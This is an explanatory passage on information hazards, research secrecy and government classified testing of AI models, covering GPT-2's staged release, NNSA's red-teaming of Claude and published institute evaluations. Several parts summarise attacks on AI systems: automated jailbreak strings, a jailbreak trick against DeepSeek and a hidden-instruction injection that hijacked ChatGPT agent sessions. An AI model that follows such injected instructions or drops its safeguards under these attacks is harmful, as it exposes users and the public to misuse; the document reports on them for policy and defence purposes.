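- An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already public, because an attacker has far too many possible methods to examine them all.
- An enemy hazard comes from information that strengthens a present or potential enemy.
- A development hazard comes from progress that gives people in general a dangerous ability, whoever their rivals happen to be.

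Redacting a report removes the data hazard but may leave the idea and attention hazards. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that his group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept warning that they were easy to make. But Bostrom pointed out that visible secrecy can also attract attention, because an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

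He thought the best response to an information hazard was often to ignore it, since the benefits of knowledge usually outweigh the harms, and he did not turn his list into a rule for withholding. When the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be to release more. He also cited a study of the US Federal Reserve, which found that publishing detailed transcripts of policy meetings seemed to make members less willing to dissent. A company could reasonably cite that finding to keep its internal safety arguments private, but it would be a poor reason to hide test results.

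Bostrom defined "information hazard" broadly, to cover true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Almost any useful finding fits this definition, so a company can describe an ordinary trade secret as an information hazard without saying anything false. The term is more useful when whoever uses it also says which kind of hazard they mean and who would exploit the information.

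### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five laboratories independently discover the same way to make AI models much better at breaking into computers, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. All five want to do the right thing, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging publication to be safe. The probability that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. The probability that at least one publishes is therefore

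P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

where p is each laboratory's chance of error and N is the number of laboratories. With ten laboratories P rises to 65%, and with twenty to 88%. To bring the risk for five laboratories back down to 10%, each would have to err only about 2% of the time.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem after the "winner's curse" in auctions in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Armstrong (2016) explained in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, since every other bidder valued the item at less. Similarly, the laboratory that publishes is the one with the most favourable view of publishing, even if nobody is selfish or biased.

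The formula applies only if the laboratories' errors are independent. Researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences probably make similar mistakes. If all five laboratories always reached the same verdict, the risk would stay at 10%. For a real group, the risk lies between 10% and the formula's result.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could pool their reasoning. They could also set a higher bar for acting. In one version of the model, each of four agents should act only if its estimate of the benefit is above zero by about the size of a typical error. A third option is to vote, and a majority of the five laboratories would wrongly approve publication less than 1% of the time. But laboratories can't vote on a discovery without telling one another about it,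 which may be what they are trying to avoid, and they may not know who else has made it.

The probabilities are different when a finding ought to be published. Suppose the five laboratories have discovered that a widely used safety technique fails, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the probability that all five stay silent is 1 in 100,000. If only one laboratory has the finding, the probability of silence is 10%, because nobody else can correct its mistake. A rule that all five must agree before publication raises the probability of silence to 41%, because one mistaken veto is enough. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and regard it as the same curse in reverse.

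So a group has the most reason to defer to others when many groups could publish a dangerous result, and the least when it alone holds a warning. A group that works in secret often can't tell which situation it is in.

Bostrom and colleagues, who proposed the principle of conformity, conceded that historical support for it is mixed at best. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on that concession. In defense of the principle, Bostrom and colleagues argued that people may remember successful mavericks better than disastrous ones, and that a vote in Ellsberg's case might properly have included outsiders. The second argument matters for secret risks because a vote among those who hold a secret leaves out the people it endangers, who might well have voted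 to hear it.

### Openness and the race to build AI

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its founders promised to share their work, partly so that no small group would control advanced AI. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) described disagreement about sharing even among people who worked on AI safety. Many feared letting a few people build the most powerful systems and choose their values, while others feared giving those systems to everyone.

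In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected openness to be beneficial in the short run, because more people could use existing techniques cheaply. He worried most about the period just before AI surpassed human abilities. If every developer had the same algorithms and code, the leaders would be close together. If making a finished system safe then took another six months, a developer with a two-year lead could do the work and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would have to give up first place, perhaps to somebody less careful. A developer with a small lead would face the same problem if the safe version ran a hundred times slower.

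He also saw advantages in openness. Outsiders can correct a developer's optimism, and he thought developers could more easily deceive themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, which are easier to measure. Openness about abilities helps society prepare, but it may also speed up the race. A developer could publish freely at first and withhold its work later, when secrecy mattered more. But if the developer can withdraw its promise of openness, the promise doesn't guarantee that others will share the benefits.

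OpenAI said in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important.

### MIRI stops publishing by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, went further that November. Its director, Nate Soares, announced that the institute would keep most new results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

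Soares gave several reasons for the secrecy. MIRI was trying to understand the basic principles of intelligent systems so that people could align them (make them reliably pursue what their designers intend). That understanding might also help others build more powerful systems sooner. He wanted researchers to follow an idea without first worrying whether it would be safe to share. Writing papers for outsiders also took time away from research. He acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to assess the work.

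The policy reversed the usual practice in science, where researchers publish unless they have a reason not to. Its strongest justification is that a group can release a withheld result later but can't retract a published one. But a group without outside readers may spend years on a mistake. Secrecy could also cut researchers off from their colleagues. Jessica Taylor, who left MIRI in 2017, recalled in 2021 that she and others had been told not to ask what their colleagues were working on, since even a project's existence could be secret.

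In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research effort it began in 2017 had largely failed, in the sense that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it. By early 2024 MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, since the problem was extremely hard and researchers who published freely had not solved it either. But most of the withheld work remains unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have been dangerous, useful or neither.

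Although MIRI withheld its methods, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky warned publicly for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, most prominently in *TIME* magazine in March 2023.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried a more limited kind of secrecy with GPT-2, a model that learned to predict the next word from 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, announced that OpenAI would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. OpenAI described the research in a paper and released a much smaller version, but withheld the training data, the training code and the larger models. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

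OpenAI then released larger versions one at a time. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explained that the intervals gave the company time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found text from three of the four versions:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
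|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model. This comparison is sensible for a single release, but a developer who judges each model only against the previous one could end up releasing a dangerous model through a series of small steps.

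Other tests were less reassuring. In an earlier Cornell experiment, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked some of the samples to imitate a real disinformation campaign. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model further to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. On a website with a million genuine posts, a detector that misjudged 5% of them would wrongly flag 50,000. OpenAI released the detector anyway, but admitted it could also help people evade detection.

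By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence that the delay worked, because the result would have been the same if the model had never been very dangerous. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model divided opinion from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academic language researchers were mostly negative, and that some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI research could continue responsibly only if developers considered misuse before releasing a model.

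The episode was also a test of the unilateralist's curse. On 20 August OpenAI said that it had spoken to more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a model of the largest size. Some other developers had also adopted staged releases. OpenAI found coordination difficult, partly because it did not know whom to approach elsewhere. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They reasoned that withholding a model gave little protection if students could reproduce it. They may have been right, in which case their release was not a mistake and the curse did not apply. Either way, their release meant that the other groups' restraint no longer made much difference.

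Nobody now treats GPT-2 as dangerous. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, reproduced the largest version for about $672, and far more capable models had already been free to download for years. OpenAI overestimated the harm this model could do, or at least worried much too early. It was more clearly right that people would eventually use language models for fraud and propaganda, and that it is better to study a model before release than afterwards.

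In March 2023 OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training methods from its technical report on the model, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that its early policy of openness had been wrong. With GPT-2, outsiders could examine OpenAI's stated fears and see when the company dropped them. But when a company gives commercial and safety reasons together, outsiders cannot tell how much it would have published if safety had been the only concern.

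### When publication helps defenders

OpenAI had borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where it means telling a software's maker about a flaw before telling the public, a practice also called coordinated disclosure. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that AI researchers had adopted this model, and its optimism about publication, too readily.

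Shevlane and Dafoe compared how much publishing research helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have discovered the method anyway and whether they have the skill and equipment to use it. How much it helps defenders depends on how many people will start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily everyone who needs it can adopt it.

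Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders by these standards. An attacker may already know about it, a programmer can usually repair it completely, and an automatic update can deliver the repair to millions of computers. Convincing fake text exploits readers' trust, which a software update cannot fix. Detectors help, but GPT-2's was not accurate enough to use alone, and a propagandist can adjust the text until it passes. Publication might still have been right for GPT-2, since the model was cheap to replicate. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that researchers have to establish case by case whether publication favours defenders, and that biology or nuclear physics may sometimes be a better guide than software.

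People who use their framework have to state what they disagree about, such as how soon others will rediscover a method, but the framework does not settle the disagreement or give a numerical answer.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, had worked with OpenAI on publication practices since 2019. In May 2021 it published six recommendations. It said researchers should disclose more in their papers about the possible effects of their work, and make discussing bad effects a normal part of research. Research leaders should review such effects earlier in a project and praise staff who identify them. Conferences and journals should make engagement with these effects a criterion in peer review, and set up a separate process for risky papers.

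These steps were modest and practical, and the advice to review early reflects what biologists had learned from the influenza papers. But the steps were voluntary and mostly concerned papers that researchers already intended to publish. They did little to address cases where a company learns of a danger and doesn't write a paper about it.

### The weapon of openness

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made the broadest argument against secrecy in his 1989 essay "The Weapon of Openness". He argued that outsiders find an open society's mistakes, and that a secretive rival can't gain this advantage without giving up its secrecy. He also argued that insiders resist openness because secret knowledge gives them status and power, so their claim that publication endangers the country deserves suspicion. In Bostrom's summary, Kantrowitz concludes that openness works better than secrecy even if military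 strength is all that matters, at least in peacetime, and that a country should adopt it without waiting for its rivals.

Kantrowitz drew some of his evidence from the dispute over academic cryptography. The National Security Agency had complained that a few mathematicians publishing openly might reveal techniques that foreign governments would otherwise miss. He reasoned that the agency must therefore believe a small open effort could discover what large secret programmes abroad could not. He thought secret programmes in the United States might well miss such discoveries too.

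Bostrom challenged the idea that a country can stay safe by inventing faster than its rivals can copy. Secrets may leak faster when the leader is further ahead, in which case speeding up gains the leader little and brings both sides sooner to more destructive weapons. Some technologies also reach a limit, after which the followers catch up. A leader who wants to stay ahead for as long as possible might therefore do better to advance slowly.

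A more basic reply is that Kantrowitz was writing about rival states. A state that falls behind in research becomes weaker, but a criminal with a published method for making a pathogen doesn't have to keep up with anybody and needs to succeed only once. The case for openness is therefore weaker for methods that a few people could use against everyone. Kantrowitz's warning about insiders still applies to these methods as much as to any other secret, and it is hard to explain the Atomic Energy Commission's insurance reviewers without that warning.

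### Whether a private group may keep a grave finding

Bostrom thought that openness about techniques for controlling AI "seems unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much about other matters, but in practice it often does. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, came partly from researchers who wanted to make AI safer. It also helped turn language models into successful products, including ChatGPT in November 2022, which intensified the race that some of those researchers feared.

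The discovery of a weakness is even harder to classify, because publishing it both warns people about the weakness and shows them how to exploit it. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published an automated way to find strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety training. The strings often worked on commercial models as well as on the open models used to find them. The researchers told the companies before publishing and argued that any determined team would have found the method. The companies could block the published strings but had no general fix.

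It is more useful to ask what each part of a project would let a reader do than whether the whole project counts as safety or capability research. The finding that a safety training method fails under automated attack mostly helps people who rely on that method. The attack code helps both attackers and defenders. A new training method that doubles a model's skill at hacking mostly helps people who build or misuse such models, even if a safety team discovered it.

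A private group that believes it has found a grave risk has a good case for keeping the method secret, at least for a time, if others could misuse it and nobody has a defence. It has a much weaker case for hiding the existence of the risk from everyone, because a single group can easily overestimate or underestimate a risk, and a company also has money at stake. If the conditions for a duty that emerged from the cases on radiation and poison gas apply here too, a group with credible knowledge of the risk must tell somebody who can reduce the danger, in the least harmful way available.

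Idea hazards are a difficult exception because even a one-sentence warning reveals most of the secret. The group could still show the full result to a few outside experts who have no stake in it. They might find that the danger is smaller than the group feared, as happened with the new botulinum toxin, or that others have already found the same result. But if they confirm the danger, someone with the power to act on it still needs to know, and for most of this period no government had an office responsible for receiving such reports about AI models.

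## Governments test AI models in classified settings, 2023 to May 2026

The first government offices that could plausibly receive such reports opened in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce the government had started that spring. Its American counterpart was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Both hired researchers to test whether frontier models could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

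Neither institute could require companies to hand over a model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies at Bletchley promised the British institute access to models before release. It also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 did require developers of the largest models to report some of their own test results to the Commerce Department, but it relied on a 1950 law about military supplies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and from then on American testers saw only what developers chose to show them.

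### The agreements of 2024 and the president's memorandum

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the American institute test their models for national security risks before and after release. Two months later President Biden issued a national security memorandum, which also had a classified annex. The public text, White House (2024), divided the testing among several agencies and specified who would receive the results:

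| Agency | Task | Deadline | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Test at least two frontier models before release, with the developers' cooperation | 180 days | The president's national security adviser, other agencies, the developer |
| National Security Agency | Build a capability for fast classified tests of help with cyberattacks | 120 days | The institute, within 30 days of each test |
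| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department | Build a capability for nuclear and radiological tests, some of them using Restricted Data | 120 days, with first evaluations by 180 | The institute within 30 days; the president once a year |
| Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute | Plan classified tests of help with chemical and biological weapons | 210 days | The national security adviser receives the plan |

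The last column does not include the public. The institute also had to send the president a yearly summary of its findings and any fixes it considered necessary, but the White House did not ask for a public version. If an agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer. That is sensible because the developer can change the model, but the memorandum did not assign anyone to warn the people at risk. Its closest provision was an instruction to publish unclassified guidance on known AI security weaknesses "where appropriate".

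The planners of the chemical and biological tests also had to make sure nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. A government that secretly studies how an AI model could help make a pathogen may look to other countries as if it is making one. Secrecy therefore creates a diplomatic problem that it doesn't create in tests of hacking skills, where rivals already assume hostile intent.

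In November 2024 the institute formed a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Pentagon, the NSA, Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories. They were to develop tests together and share staff and equipment.

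All the deadlines for these tests fell after President Trump took office, and the testing continued under his administration. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign models as well as American ones. The British government had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By May 2026 the TRAINS taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

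### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and support testing in classified environments. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen.

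Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to discuss explosives may still contain detailed information about them, and a thief who copied its weights could train it to stop refusing. Testing without safeguards measures what the model can do, including what the safeguards would keep from an ordinary user. The results are more alarming and easier to misread than those from tests with safeguards in place, so a developer has a reason to keep them private even when nobody could misuse them.

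Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that industry groups welcomed the agreements. The agreements remained voluntary, and NIST has no legal power to punish a company that refuses a test or ignores the result. CAISI therefore needs the developers' goodwill and will probably hesitate to publish anything that embarrasses them.

### Why only cleared staff could judge Claude's answers

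To find out whether a chatbot helps with nuclear weapons, a tester must know which of its answers are correct, and which of the correct ones are secret. A physicist without a clearance can check answers against published physics, but can't tell whether a plausible dimension for a bomb component matches a real design, because the real figure is Restricted Data. Even a list of test questions may reveal sensitive information, since it shows which steps specialists think are hard. Anthropic could not lawfully obtain the classified answers for uncleared staff, so it could not grade its own model, Claude.

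In April 2024 NNSA, which maintains US nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to get dangerous answers out of it, in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in such an environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* made the project public that November. NNSA then tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot that was due to run until February 2025.

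Anthropic did not disclose the findings, though it said it would share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run similar tests. A week before the announcement, it had launched a partnership to supply Claude to US intelligence agencies. The government was thus becoming a customer for the product it was testing. This gave it a reason to want the product to be safe, but it may also have had a reason not to reveal that it had bought an unsafe one.

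### The nuclear classifier

The project's main public result came in August 2025, a date that Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) supplies. It was a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the company and NNSA built it although each had information it could not give the other:

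1. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. To avoid handing over users' conversations, Anthropic generated artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless, from examples that NNSA supplied.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic refined it and repeated the test.

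The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts.

These numbers reveal a little more than Anthropic spelled out. All the errors were missed worrying prompts. They made up 3.8% of the whole set and 5.2% of the worrying prompts, so the worrying share must have been

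3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%

If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were worrying and 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11. Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish that false alarms never happen. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would have about a 9% chance of making no mistakes on 80. In real use, nearly all conversations that mention nuclear weapons are harmless, so even a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 1,000 in every 100,000.

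Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. The classifier flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, then labelled them harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic reported these as examples and gave no error rates for real use.

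The 94.8% figure has a more basic limit. Anthropic derived both the classifier and the test prompts from NNSA's guidance, so the test mostly measured whether the classifier followed that guidance. Only people with clearances can judge the separate question of whether the list of signs covers what a competent weapons designer would ask.

Anthropic and NNSA did not publish the list, the prompts, or the standard NNSA used to judge an answer dangerous. They also did not disclose the most important finding, whether Claude had ever given the testers information it should not have had. They might have built the classifier because Claude had revealed secrets, or only as a precaution for later models.

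NNSA could defend its silence with the reasoning that the judges accepted in the Khashoggi case. Confirming a leak would tell hostile governments that Claude was worth questioning. If NNSA announced only reassuring results, people would suspect a leak whenever it said nothing about a model. This argument is good while the model is in use but weakens with time, and Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025. NNSA could still fear that later models had learned the same things, but a delayed one-sentence verdict on a retired model would give an attacker very little.

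### Whether a model's output can be Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by subject, so it has no obvious exception for text written by a machine. Zhang and Henderson conclude that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well communicate Restricted Data, even if it assembled the instructions from public sources. The government made much the same argument about a magazine article in the *Progressive* case.

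They distinguish between two kinds of model. If a company runs a model on its own computers and can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers count as Restricted Data. If the company publishes the weights, no filter is reliable, and the weights themselves might be "born secret" from the moment the model learned the information. Restricting only the answers in the first case is partly a matter of convenience, because a filter doesn't change the weights. If the weights of a commercial model were Restricted Data, every engineer and data centre that handled them would need government approval, and it is hard to imagine an official wanting to enforce that.

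The White House memorandum told the Energy Department to advise the president each year on whether any model needed corrective action to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data.

For a criminal conviction, prosecutors would also need to prove the intent or "reason to believe" that the act requires. A model can't have that intent in any sense a court now recognises, so the argument would be about its developer. Zhang and Henderson point out that leading developers have publicly warned that their models may soon help with nuclear and other weapons, and that prosecutors could cite those warnings as evidence of what the developers had reason to believe. A company that said nothing would be in a slightly safer legal position, which is awkward for anyone who wants companies to be candid about risks.

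Zhang and Henderson think there is a "high chance" that a court would find such output unlawful. That seems too confident, because the only direct precedent is a preliminary injunction that no appeals court reviewed, and the required state of mind would be much harder to prove in a criminal trial than it was in 1979. A careful lawyer would still worry about the risk.

Independent testers face more legal risk than the companies because they have fewer lawyers and no standing arrangement with the government. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a researcher who prompts a model into revealing nuclear secrets could face penalties under the Atomic Energy Act and the Espionage Act for receiving or mishandling them, though they add that the use of AI raises new legal questions. The researcher also can't easily find out what is prohibited. Energy Department rules generally forbid cleared staff to comment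 on whether a public statement about weapon design is correct, because a correction would itself reveal something. A sensible university group will therefore avoid nuclear questions, leaving only government employees and contractors to check NNSA's judgment.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a procedure for asking. They argue that private conversations may be enough for a few large companies, but that smaller developers will soon build models of similar ability. They also doubt that controlling information can work for long if an ordinary person can ask a model to reconstruct it. In that case, controls on uranium and plutonium would matter more.

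In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons their models helped create, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that even if he had signed it, the Atomic Energy Act might have overridden its nuclear provisions, because the Act already controls nuclear weapons information and lacks a clause preserving state powers. If so, a state could not impose its own rules on what a model reveals about nuclear weapons.

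The argument is weaker when a state imposes liability for injuries without regulating the information itself. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed state-law damages for a worker's plutonium contamination, although federal law controlled nuclear safety. The Atomic Energy Act also does not cover most biological or cyber risks, which are most of what state legislators worry about.

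### What the two institutes published

By May 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, had published results at very different levels of detail. UK AISI said early in 2024 that it would release selected results and withhold proprietary or sensitive material. That May it reported on five models under colour names. Several of them answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctoral training. They solved hacking exercises meant for school pupils but struggled with university-level ones, and all five gave harmful answers after simple attempts to get round their safeguards. Because the report used colour names, readers could not tell which companies' safeguards had failed.

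In November and December 2024 the two institutes jointly reported on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The reports named the models and compared them with earlier ones. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 publicly available hacking challenges, against 35% for the best earlier model. Since the challenges were public, outsiders could repeat this part of the work. The institutes tested both models before release but published their results about four weeks after Claude's release and two weeks after o1's.

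After 2024, CAISI's fullest public reports were about Chinese models. In autumn 2025 it found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, against 8% for the American models it chose for comparison. Nextgov/FCW summarised CAISI's findings as showing that DeepSeek was less accurate, less secure and less cost-efficient. CAISI could publish this without asking permission because DeepSeek lets people download its weights. Publishing also suited an administration that wanted to show American models were better. CAISI's figures may be sound, but it published no equally full report on the failings of American models in the same period.

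In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two new weaknesses in its ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them with a hidden instruction could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day and described it afterwards without giving enough detail to repeat the attack. This followed software researchers' practice of coordinated disclosure, and it went well because OpenAI could repair the weaknesses quickly.

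UK AISI published more about general trends. In December 2025 it reported, based on tests of more than 30 models, that the best ones completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth at the start of 2024. It had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though the time its experts needed had risen from ten minutes for one model to over seven hours for another released six months later. In April 2026 it again named a model, reporting that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

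Both institutes withheld their private test questions and the exact prompts that defeated safeguards, and said the least about chemistry and biology. They had good reasons, since developers may train models on published questions and attackers can reuse published prompts.

The missing totals are harder to justify. NIST reported more than 40 evaluations without stating how many it had published, and CAISI had released only a handful of reports by then. Some of the others covered unreleased models, and withholding those results protects companies' plans. Others may have produced little of interest. But a reader who sees five reports out of 40 can't tell whether the other 35 were better, worse or about the same. A list of model names, test dates and subjects would help without revealing methods, although entries for unreleased models would have to wait.

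### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

In June 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a way to get findings about dangerous AI capabilities to people who could act on them. Their report drew on interviews with 66 experts in government, companies, universities and research groups. They found that nobody in the US government was responsible for collecting such findings from everyone who might make them. A worried researcher did not know whom to tell and might post the discovery online instead.

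The proposal has three roles. "Finders" discover a capability and report it to a "coordinator", an office that checks how serious the report is and passes it to "defenders", who act on it. Finders may be developers, hired testers, independent researchers or government staff. Defenders include the developer, the agency responsible for that kind of danger, and companies such as cloud providers or DNA suppliers.

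In one of the report's invented examples, a company discovers halfway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who alerts CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The agency repeats the test and informs the White House, while the company guards the model more closely. Agencies then use the model to find and patch flaws in power and water systems. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

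O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would initially need $8 million a year and 15 staff to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. Most early reports would come from five to ten companies, each testing its models about four times a year. They suggested several government bodies that could host the coordinator. NIST's institute had the expertise and might frighten companies less because it was not a regulator. CISA already handled warnings about cyberattacks. The Energy Department had classified laboratories, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau already received reports under Biden's executive order.

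The October 2024 memorandum adopted a small part of this idea by making the institute the government's channel to developers, and CAISI later became industry's main contact for testing. Neither step created a protected route for independent researchers or worried employees.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the plan helps defenders only if attackers do not yet know about the capability, or know about it but can't get a model that has it. Neither condition lasts long once a developer has published the weights. The example also depends on defenders patching the flaws within a year, an optimistic timeline for the old equipment in many waterworks. There may be no equivalent of a patch for a new way of making a pathogen.

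Deciding what to report is also hard, and many interviewees thought the existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Under a vague rule, nervous companies would send the office too many trivial reports, while others would keep quiet for fear that the legal protections did not cover them. A single office holding many descriptions of dangerous capabilities would also attract spies.

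The most debatable part of O'Brien and colleagues' proposal is its protection of companies' reputations. They want the coordinator to ensure that companies that report do not risk regulatory liability, lost trade secrets or "reputational damage". Without this protection, companies may not report voluntarily. But the Atomic Energy Commission also had reputations in mind when it hid the plutonium injections, and an office that promises companies discretion may find it hard to publish anything later. Software researchers usually limit this danger by setting a date after which they will publish, whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. O'Brien and colleagues want to give defenders as much time as possible, which works against setting a fixed date.

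### Classifying AI research by law

Some people would go much further and let the government classify AI research itself, including private research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how such a law could survive in American courts. Scher works at MIRI, which stopped publishing most of its results in 2018. Mark and Scher call the policy sound but do not insist that governments put it first. They compare computer chips to fissile material and new algorithms to nuclear physics. They reason that controlling chips would no longer be enough if an algorithm let anyone train a dangerous model on a few of them.

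No existing law gives the government this power in general. The executive order on classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, and the Invention Secrecy Act applies to patent applications. Mark and Scher also reject the 1950 law behind Biden's order as a basis for it, because Congress wrote that law to secure supplies, not to restrict publication. They conclude that Congress would have to pass a new statute, because the Supreme Court now expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. The Atomic Energy Act could serve as the model.

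The larger obstacle is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic research fully and commercial research perhaps somewhat less. They think courts would probably protect the algorithms that people write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are numbers that only a machine uses. In a 1990s dispute over encryption software, judges treated an academic's human-readable source code as speech but did not extend that treatment to machine-readable code. The government later dropped its appeal, so the question is still open.

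Marking a private paper "secret" becomes a prior restraint only when the government goes to court, or uses some other order, to stop publication. Courts presume that such an order is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher apply a test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, under which the government must show that publication would certainly cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm to the country or its people. Each of these conditions is hard to meet for AI research. If a paper described a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the harm would be indirect, because somebody would first have to use the method to build a model and then misuse that model. The harm would take months or years, and it might never happen.

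When the government went to court over the hydrogen bomb article, it could point to the damage nuclear weapons had already done. In September 2025 Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration for AI, and they doubted that courts would accept a speculative risk, even one to human survival. A law would therefore have the best chance in court if officials used it only where they had hard evidence of danger. That evidence might come from a secret test like the one NNSA ran on Claude, and a judge would then have to assess it in private.

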